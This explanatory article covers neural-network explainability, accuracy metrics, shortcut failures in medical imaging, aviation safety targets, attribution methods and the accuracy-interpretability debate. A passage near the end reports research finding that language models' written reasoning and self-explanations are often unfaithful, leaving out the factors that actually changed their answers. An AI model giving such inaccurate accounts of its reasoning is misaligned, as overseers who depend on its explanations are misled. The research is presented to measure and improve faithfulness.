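# Explainability and accuracy in safety-critical uses of neural networks

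## What do accuracy, explanation and safety-critical use mean?

Explainability means being understandable to people. In artificial intelligence, the word is mostly used about neural networks, models that people train on examples instead of programming step by step. Neural networks read X-rays, recognise pedestrians and lane markings for cars and, in research prototypes, locate the runway for a landing aircraft. They are often the most accurate tool for such tasks, but they are also the standard example of a black box, a model whose workings a person cannot follow from input to output, even with full access to it.

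Concern about using black boxes in dangerous settings predates the current technology. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) cites Gerald Peterson, who wrote in 1993 that neural networks would stay out of critical applications until people trusted them to perform reliably, and that this trust required understanding their inner workings. Few people dispute that neural networks in these applications must be reliable, but there is still disagreement about whether understanding them is the only way to achieve this or one of several, and whether it reduces accuracy.

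### How a network learns, and why its weights explain little

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe how neural networks are usually trained. Suppose a hospital wants a network that identifies chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Its engineers collect many X-rays, each labelled by a radiologist. The network takes in the pixel values and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The network then outputs a score, which is useless at first. The training program measures the error E between scores and labels, calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight w would raise or lower E, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. The new weight is w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the step size. The program repeats this over many small batches of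 X-rays until the average error stops falling.

Developers of a neural network that detects collapsed lungs never write down what one looks like. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanism it produces. They have all the weights and could in principle redo the arithmetic behind any output by hand, but that would reproduce the score without giving a reason for it.

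Large networks are hard to understand partly because they have hundreds of millions of weights or more. The connections between neurons, the small summing units in each layer, add to the difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many different jobs. An engineer therefore usually can't find a neuron that could simply be labeled "edge of the lung". A network may also use a method unfamiliar to people, even for a trivial task. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, a way of breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

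### What accuracy figures measure

Engineers test a trained network on held-out data, which are examples with known answers left out of training. A network can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so only new examples show whether it has learned anything general. Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of held-out examples that the network gets right. The table gives imaginary counts for 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show the condition.

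| | Network flags the X-ray | Network does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Condition absent | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |

The network classifies 895 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly, an accuracy of 89.5%. A program that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly, an accuracy of 95%, so the two kinds of error need separate counts. A false negative is a sick patient the network misses. There are ten, so the sensitivity, the share of real cases the network catches, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A false positive is a healthy patient the network flags. There are 95, so fewer than a third of the 135 flagged patients have the condition.

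The network gives each patient a score and answers yes or no by comparing it with a cut-off. If the hospital lowers the cut-off, the network misses fewer patients but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a particular cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With 50 positives and 950 negatives there are 47,500 pairs, and the AUC is the share that the model ranks correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC cannot be calculated from the table, which records only the decisions at one cut-off.

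All these figures are averages over the patients in the test set, and a good average can hide failure on the patients who most need help. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, so the network did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can kill them. The network had used the drain as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set came with a drain,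 the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases.

The same researchers have a less dramatic example that is perhaps more worrying, because the overall results look so good. A hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of 643 fractures and so missed about 12. About seven of those were among the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone), which made up an eighth of all the fractures. Sensitivity was 90% on 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. The gap was statistically significant, but with so few cases one more miss would lower that figure by more than two points. Because rare groups contain few cases, errors in them are hard to measure and easy to overlook.

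*Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) reports that gaps of this kind can exceed 20% and advises evaluators to test the relevant subsets separately. To do this, someone must know which subsets to test. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the data available to developers do not always identify the clinically important groups. In the chest-drain case, a radiologist had to label the drains for this purpose.

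### What makes a use safety-critical

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a standard definition, under which a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or significantly damage property or the environment. Whether a neural network is safety-critical therefore depends on how it is used. An image network is not safety-critical when it sorts holiday photographs, but it is when a car relies on its output to decide when to brake.

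Aviation has the most explicit numerical safety targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failure conditions by severity. The worst grade, "catastrophic", is for conditions that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic condition should occur on the order of once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying), or less often.

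The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which left those systems an allowance of one in ten million. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard turned out to be impractical. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

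10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The one-in-a-billion figure is thus a limit for one failure condition, based partly on round-number guesses, and the FAA warns against reading it as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting it on paper is not enough, because the rules also forbid designs in which any single failure leads to catastrophe, and an applicant cannot rely on a calculation if experience indicates that such a failure can occur. The safety record is still impressive. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, put actual fatal accident rates, over roughly forty million commercial flights a year, within a factor of ten to a hundred of the target.

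They also explain why neural networks fit poorly into this tradition. Aircraft engineers made progress by specifying and understanding every step of a component, including software. A network has no such specification, so in practice the case for using it tends to rest only on its score on held-out data. That score may be a poor guide to how the network handles inputs outside the test set, and it cannot readily distinguish a network with a sound general method from one that depends on a shortcut.

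Engineers usually argue such matters in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driving system, the stated use includes an operational design domain, meaning the conditions (roads, speeds, weather) in which its makers intend it to work. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them. Engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

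A safety case does not have to show zero risk. *Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019) describes how engineers make one for cars. They list the hazards, assess how probable and how controllable each one is, look for root causes and write safety requirements to address them. They then link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, so that an outside assessor can trace the connections. With a neural network, tracing a requirement leads to hundreds of millions of weights, which no reviewer can read as source code. Borg asks whether engineers should trace requirements to the model's design, the weights or particular training examples. He does not settle the question, but he is sure that certification will have to wait until engineers can explain why such a system is safe.

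### Two routes to an explanation

Engineers can build an interpretable model, one whose route to an output a person can follow without a separate explanation. Examples include decision trees, which work through a chain of simple questions, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs. However, Beaudouin and colleagues note that a tree with hundreds or thousands of branches itself needs explaining. Alternatively, engineers can keep a black-box model and use a separate method to produce an account of its output afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. For an image, this is often a heat map showing which pixels supposedly mattered most.

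Beaudouin and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while other writers distinguish them in various ways. The difference between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation matters more than the terms. A person can directly read how an interpretable model computes its answer. A post-hoc explanation is a separate claim about a model, and it can be false. Beaudouin and colleagues describe explanations based only on how outputs change with inputs as "an educated guess".

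Explanations can therefore be judged on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Take the collapsed-lung network again and imagine two heat maps for a patient with a drain, one bright along the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look, and one bright over the drain. If the network was relying on the drain, the second map is faithful and the first is not, even though the first would look more convincing to the radiologist. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), on attempts to reverse-engineer networks, lists this problem among the field's main difficulties. Researchers must distinguish the model's own computation from an interpretation that people have imposed on it, and they have no accepted metric for doing so.

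### Who wants an explanation

What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly automated car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The driver, as the system's operator, has almost no time and needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must act. The example is somewhat optimistic, since a system that has failed to detect a cyclist cannot easily report the failure. Operators with more time, such as radiologists, may want additional information that puts the output in its clinical context.

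To find out why detection failed and fix it, the developer needs details about the model and its training data, such as signs that the network relies on backgrounds, which a dashboard warning would not provide. A certifier decides before the car goes on sale whether it will behave acceptably throughout its operational design domain, and may have no failure to investigate. An explanation of one output is therefore of little use to a certifier unless it supports a claim about the network's other outputs.

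The accident investigator wants a full record of what each part of the system was doing. That record has to be planned in advance, and storage is expensive; Beaudouin and colleagues cite a proposal for vehicle data recorders that would keep only the last three hours of driving. The affected person, here the cyclist, may want grounds to contest what happened. People in that position often benefit most from a counterfactual, a statement of the smallest change that would have led to a different result.

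### Three different trade-offs

A "trade-off between explainability and performance" can refer to any of three choices, and evidence about one does not settle the other two.

1. Model accuracy against interpretability. A team that insists on a model people can follow may have to accept more errors. OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, and found that at a given size more zeros made a model easier to interpret and less capable, while larger models could do better on both counts. Beaudouin and colleagues suspect that the conflict exists largely because designers built most algorithms with only accuracy in mind.

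2. Simplicity of an explanation against its faithfulness. Here the model, and its accuracy, stay as they are. A short explanation leaves things out, and some of what it leaves out may have decided the output. One well-known post-hoc method, LIME, builds the tension into its formula, with one term that favours few features and another that favours closeness to the model's behaviour around the case in hand.

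3. Effort spent on explaining against effort spent on testing. Explanations cost design work, storage and development time, and a team could put the same money into collecting X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs. The two are not always rivals, though. A heat map that kept lighting up over chest drains would have told the testers which patients to count separately.

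## How are explanations of a neural network produced?

Post-hoc methods explain a trained network without changing its weights. Most of them are feature attributions, which assign each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, these numbers can be drawn as a heat map called a saliency map. Other methods search for a small change to the input that would alter the output, or examine the values inside the network. A language model can also write an explanation of its own behavior.

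Two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output even when neither contains a mistake. This is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### A two-input example

The network is f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). ReLU is the simple function that many networks apply to their sums: it leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. The example comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. To make it concrete, let x1 be 1 if an X-ray shows the edge of a collapsed lung, and let x2 be 1 if it shows a chest drain. The four possible patients score as follows:

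f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = 1, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,1) = 1

Either sign alone gives a full score, and having both does not raise it. The patient has both signs, so the input is (1,1). Some methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of evidence, which here is (0,0).

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Training uses the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead took the derivative of the network's score S with respect to each pixel, and used its size as the pixel's saliency:

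M_i = |∂S/∂x_i|

Near a given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A gradient map therefore shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed very slightly. It requires no baseline and only one backward pass through the network, so it takes very little computation.

At (1,1) the sum inside the ReLU is −1. A slight change in either input leaves the sum negative, so the output stays at 1 and both derivatives are 0.

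In deep networks the gradient can also be erratic. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) shows this with successive video frames of a weightlifter, where the gradient for "barbell" changed much faster than the score itself. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Each copy requires another pass through the network, and the user must choose how much noise to add.

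Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with the flat region differently. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that input has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

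In the example, the line runs through the points (α, α). Until α reaches ½, the two inputs sum to less than 1 and each derivative is 1. After that, the output is constant and each derivative is 0. Each derivative averages ½ along the line and each input changes by 1, so each input's share is ½. The two shares add up to 1, the difference between f(1,1) and f(0,0). Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the shares always add up to this difference, a property they named completeness.

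A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the line started at (½, ½), where f is already 1, both inputs would get 0. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-black image. The formula then gives 0 to any black pixel, regardless of how the network uses it, because the pixel's value doesn't change along the line. This is a problem for X-rays of a collapsed lung, where the escaped air looks nearly black.

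DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a baseline but needs only one backward pass. It compares each neuron's value with its value on the baseline and passes the differences back through the layers. It too gives 0.5 to each input here. The drawback of this shortcut is that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still receive different DeepLIFT scores, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed by constructing such a pair.

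### Grad-CAM

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Detectors in late layers tend to respond to parts of objects, and their maps still record roughly where those parts are.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a saliency map from these grids. Let y be the score for the class of interest and A^k the k-th feature map, with Z cells:

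α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The first line averages the gradient over each feature map to get that map's weight. The second adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to 0, which removes evidence against the class from the picture. Bright areas are therefore places where the network found patterns that raise the score for that class.

For Grad-CAM, the user chooses a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and this choice limits the detail. In VGG, a widely used image network, that layer divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Software stretches the grid over the image, so the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture look more precise than they are. A thin drain next to the edge of a lung could easily fall in the same cell as the edge. The method requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

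### Deleting inputs

Perhaps the most obvious way to find out whether part of an image matters is to remove it and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the output changed. The score for part i is

R_i = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

For the patient with both signs, removing the drain changes the score by f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 0, and removing the lung edge changes it by f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 0. Deletion therefore assigns no importance to either input, as the gradient did. Removing both together would lower the score by 1, but the number of runs needed to test combinations grows quickly. Covering a 224-by-224 image with 16-by-16 squares, one at a time, takes 196 runs of the network, and testing every pair takes another 19,110.

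To test the effect of removing a pixel, the user also has to choose what to put in its place. A grey square may lower the score because it hides something important, or because the network was not trained on images with grey squares. Samek and colleagues mention filling the gap with realistic content from another model as a remedy, but the explanation then depends on that model as well.

### LIME's local linear fit

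LIME removes many parts at once, at random, and fits a simple model to the results. For an image, the procedure that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe has four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the network on all of them.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original. Copies that resemble the original count most.
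4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the network's scores from the presence or absence of each patch, using no more than K patches.

In the formula, Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity:

minimise over g: Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weights of g are the explanation. They estimate how much each patch contributes, on average, among images similar to this one, and σ determines how close an image must be to count as similar. In the two-input network, suppose LIME fits a linear model with a constant term to all four combinations of signs. If σ is very large, the four combinations count equally and each sign gets a weight of 0.5. With σ = 1 each sign gets 0.27, and with σ = 0.5 each gets 0.02, because the only patient who scores 0 is then too far away to have much influence. LIME can therefore match either integrated gradients or deletion, depending on a setting that the reader of the explanation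 may never see.

LIME explains a network's label for an image by selecting patches of that image. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tint is everywhere. LIME doesn't need access to the network's weights, but it must run the network many times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network. For a model made of 1,000 decision trees, an explanation using 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop.

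### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the members of a team. Applied to a network, the method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. With M inputs, the share of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

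The example has only two orders. Whether the lung edge or the drain comes first, the first one raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each contributes 0.5 on average.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named their version SHAP and proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have three properties. The shares add up to the output. An absent input gets no share. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. The proof applies only once someone has decided what "absent" means, and different decisions give different shares, so it does not show that SHAP is the one right attribution, though it is sometimes read that way.

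When SHAP leaves out some inputs, it uses the network's expected output given only the remaining inputs. Practical versions often estimate this by replacing the missing inputs with values from other examples, as if the inputs were independent. With medical records, this can combine one patient's age of 21 with another's eight pregnancies, and the network's output for that imaginary patient then counts towards the explanation.

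Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the M inputs. There are 2^M subsets, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights derived from the Shapley formula. These weights make the linear model match the network exactly when all inputs are present and when none are. In the two-input network, this method gives each input 0.5, with no σ to choose.

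### Why correct calculations disagree

The gradient and deletion assign each sign a score of 0, while integrated gradients and Shapley values assign each sign 0.5. All four calculations are correct, because each method measures something different.

| Method | Question about the patient with both signs | Lung edge | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Would a very slight change in this sign alter the score? | 0 | 0 |
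| Deletion | Would the score fall if this sign alone were absent? | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | How much did this sign add as both grew steadily from absent to present? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | How much does this sign add on average, over both orders of arrival? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Which answer is useful depends on the reader. A doctor checking whether this patient's result would stand without the drain can rely on the 0 from deletion, because removing the drain doesn't change the result. But the same 0 would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the network uses drains as a shortcut, since the network gives a full score to a patient with a drain and no visible lung edge.

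Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, which is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the output equally, since neither input raises it without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

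### Counterfactuals

The counterfactual for the patient with both signs is that the score would have been 0 if the X-ray had shown neither. This avoids having to divide the credit for the score between the two signs.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets out how to find one. With the network fixed, a search looks for an input x′ that gives the desired output y′ and stays close to the original x:

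minimise over x′: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. This takes many passes through the network, and the search is usually run several times from random starting points because it can get stuck on a poor solution.

The distance d determines which changes count as small. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* illustrates this with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search looked for a change that would lower the predicted grade to the overall average. With ordinary squared distance, it found an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6, because grade averages span a narrow range and any change in them counts as small. Dividing each change by how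 much that variable typically varies gave a sensible answer, an exam score of 32.4 with the grade average unchanged.

For both Black students in the sample, the search for counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. If the search had left race unchanged, the network might still have used it, since a counterfactual shows only some of what an output depends on.

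Explanations of this kind are harder to produce for images, because the smallest change that alters a network's answer is often invisible to a person, and the result may not resemble any real image. A radiologist learns nothing from such a change. A useful search must therefore be limited to realistic images, and someone has to define which images count as realistic.

### Concept directions

Pixel-based explanations are poorly suited to a developer who suspects a shortcut and wants to test whether a network relies on chest drains across all patients. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors*, or TCAV, makes this possible by using activations, the values that the neurons in a layer take for a given input. TCAV requires no change to the network, unlike a concept bottleneck model, which engineers build around named concepts from the start.

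Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, begin with two sets of images. For the drain, one set would show drains and the other would be random; in some of their own experiments 30 images of a concept were enough. They record the activations in one layer and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction v at right angles to the classifier's boundary then represents the concept. For each image x of the class under study, such as collapsed lungs, they calculate how the class score h would respond to a small step in that direction:

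S(x) = ∇h(activations of x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of those images for which S is positive. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), a score near 1 means the concept mostly raises the class score, a score near 0 means the concept mostly lowers it, and a score of 0.5 means the concept is neutral.

The score depends on the layer and on both sets of images. Even a meaningless set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the usual practice of averaging the scores from several random sets. Each repetition takes little computation, since it requires a small classifier and a gradient for every test image.

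TCAV counts only the sign of S, so a tiny influence counts as much as a large one. It also shares the gradient's limitation where the network's score has levelled off, as it has at (1,1). S is 0 there, so the image does not count as evidence for the concept.

### Sparse dictionaries

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Sparse autoencoders search for concepts without anyone having to name them first. Neurons probably respond to so many different concepts because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons.

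Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, train a second, small network to recover those directions. It turns a vector of activations x into a longer list of numbers c, then rebuilds x from that list:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ c_i

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large values in c, so most values in c end up at 0. Each row of M is an entry in a dictionary, and an entry is active for a given input when its value in c is nonzero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer variant, JumpReLU, in which an entry must pass a threshold to count as active.

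The entries have no labels at first. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages that activate an entry, write a label, and use the label to predict the entry's activity on other text. A label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Scores for the first five entries in one layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. A more direct check is to remove an entry and see how the network's predictions change. When they removed one that was active on apostrophes, the network's prediction of a following "s" fell most.

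In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and one entry responded to mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. But the reconstructions captured only somewhat more than 65% of the variation in the activations, and about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. The computation needed for training grows with the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. Which concepts appear depends on the user's choice of layer, dictionary size and penalty α. Engineers have also applied the technique outside language, building a dictionary for a network that helps to land aircraft.

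### Explanations in words

A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) credits it to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One language model receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second language model receives only z and outputs a rebuilt version of h. Training rewards both models for making the squared error ‖h − rebuilt h‖² small.

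Both models start as copies of the one under study. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was initially unstable, so developers first train both models on activations paired with summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text. The descriptions need no labelling, but they can contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these rarer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and extended the method to several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training could worsen results on some tests of whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge or fabrication.

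The simplest method is to ask a language model why it gave its answer, which requires only some extra text. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can serve as an explanation. Both kinds of explanation are outputs of the same network that gave the answer, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers check this by shortening the reasoning, rephrasing it or inserting mistakes, and seeing whether the answer changes.

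*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's explanations of its answers by inserting a word into the question. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to help. With the word "secretly" inserted, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted word if it changed the answer and leave it out if it didn't. The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation, over many questions, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

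Two small open models began with correlations near 0. Ordinary training on examples taught them to predict which insertions would change their answers, but they still tended to omit those insertions from their explanations. Rewarding them for mentioning exactly the insertions that mattered raised the correlation to as much as 0.664. An earlier paper, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), identified the word with the most influence on each answer and trained the model on explanations built around it.

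Cheah and colleagues' test resembles deletion and has the same limitation. If two words are each enough to produce an answer, adding the second changes nothing, so the reward would penalize a model that truthfully mentioned both.

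## Does an interpretable model lose accuracy on tabular data?

In a hospital's tabular data, each row might be a patient and each column a named quantity such as age or blood pressure. People already know what the columns mean, so an interpretable model is easier to build from a table than from images or sound.

### Where the belief in a trade-off comes from

Leo Breiman's 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* is an influential early statement of the trade-off. Breiman, a statistician, had helped develop the decision tree and the random forest, which trains many trees on random variations of the data and combines their predictions. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. He argued that accuracy generally requires more complex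 models, and that analysts should get an accurate model first and then try to learn from it.

In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA drew the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability as a curve in the announcement of its explainable AI programme. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the curve is not based on data. Its axes have no units, and it is unclear what experiment could generate it. Comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network would hardly be a fair test.

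Rudin's claim is mainly about data with meaningful columns. She argues that on such data, complicated models often do no better than simple ones once analysts have prepared the data properly, and that tuning one algorithm can matter more than switching to another. Published comparisons obscure this because reviewers tend to reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to pick favourable datasets and tune the competing methods badly.

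She also thinks that readable models can raise accuracy, because they help analysts find mistakes in the data. She had worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The most accurate models in the end were sparse, meaning they used few columns.

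Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It requires more than 130 inputs, but on data from a Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences did about equally well. Rudin believes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a neural network could achieve. Short models also reduce data-entry errors because they need fewer inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

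Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reply that a trade-off could exist for some real tasks even if it is absent from many. They expect it where data contain "hidden patterns", meaning combinations of inputs too numerous or complex for people to write down. Their evidence comes mostly from images, language and games, so it does not show whether tabular data contain such patterns.

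### What restricting a model can and cannot do

Let R(f) be the error rate of a model f on all future cases, and R* the lowest error rate that any model could achieve. A team chooses a class of models F, for example all decision trees with at most eight endpoints. Let f_F be the best model in that class and f̂ the one that training finds. Then

R(f̂) − R* = [R(f_F) − R*] + [R(f̂) − R(f_F)]

Statisticians call the first bracket the approximation error. It measures the error due to what the class cannot express. Restricting the class can never reduce this error, because the larger class also contains the best model in the smaller one.

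An additive model shows how a restriction can hurt. It gives each column its own curve and adds up the readings:

score = a + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k)

A doctor can plot each curve in an additive model and see, for example, how the predicted risk changes with age. Suppose that either of two drugs alone protects a patient, but taking neither or both is dangerous. This is an interaction, because the effect of one column depends on another. An additive model's scores for "neither" and "both" always have the same total as its scores for "only the first" and "only the second", so it cannot put the first pair above a cut-off and the second pair below it. A small decision tree can classify all four combinations correctly, as can an additive model with an extra term for the pair of drugs, and both remain readable.

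The second bracket is the estimation error, the price of having limited data. A large class contains many models that fit the training examples by luck, and training may pick one of them. For a finite class and n independent examples, if training picks the model with the fewest errors, a standard result guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

R(f̂) − R(f_F) ≤ 2 √[(ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

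With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the estimation error is at most 5.9 percentage points for a class of a million models and at most 37 points for a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models. With a million examples, these bounds fall to 0.6 and 3.7 points. An interpretable model can therefore be more accurate than a black box when data are scarce, even if the black box would be more accurate with unlimited data.

Large networks usually do much better than these worst-case limits suggest. Crook and colleagues cite theoretical work indicating that networks often avoid overfitting even when they have more weights than training examples. The simpler model will therefore not necessarily be more accurate on a small dataset.

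### Why one of the best models may be simple

Breiman's essay also contained the seed of an argument against the trade-off. He noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set collects all the models that come close to the best:

Rashomon set = { f in F : R̂(f) ≤ R̂(best) + ε }

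Here R̂ is the error measured on the available data and ε is a tolerance, perhaps one percentage point. With finite data, many models can fall within that tolerance. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and its members differ widely, it probably includes some that a simple function can approximate closely, so it probably also includes a simple model that is nearly as accurate. She suspects that large sets are common, because random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform similarly on the same table despite their different forms.

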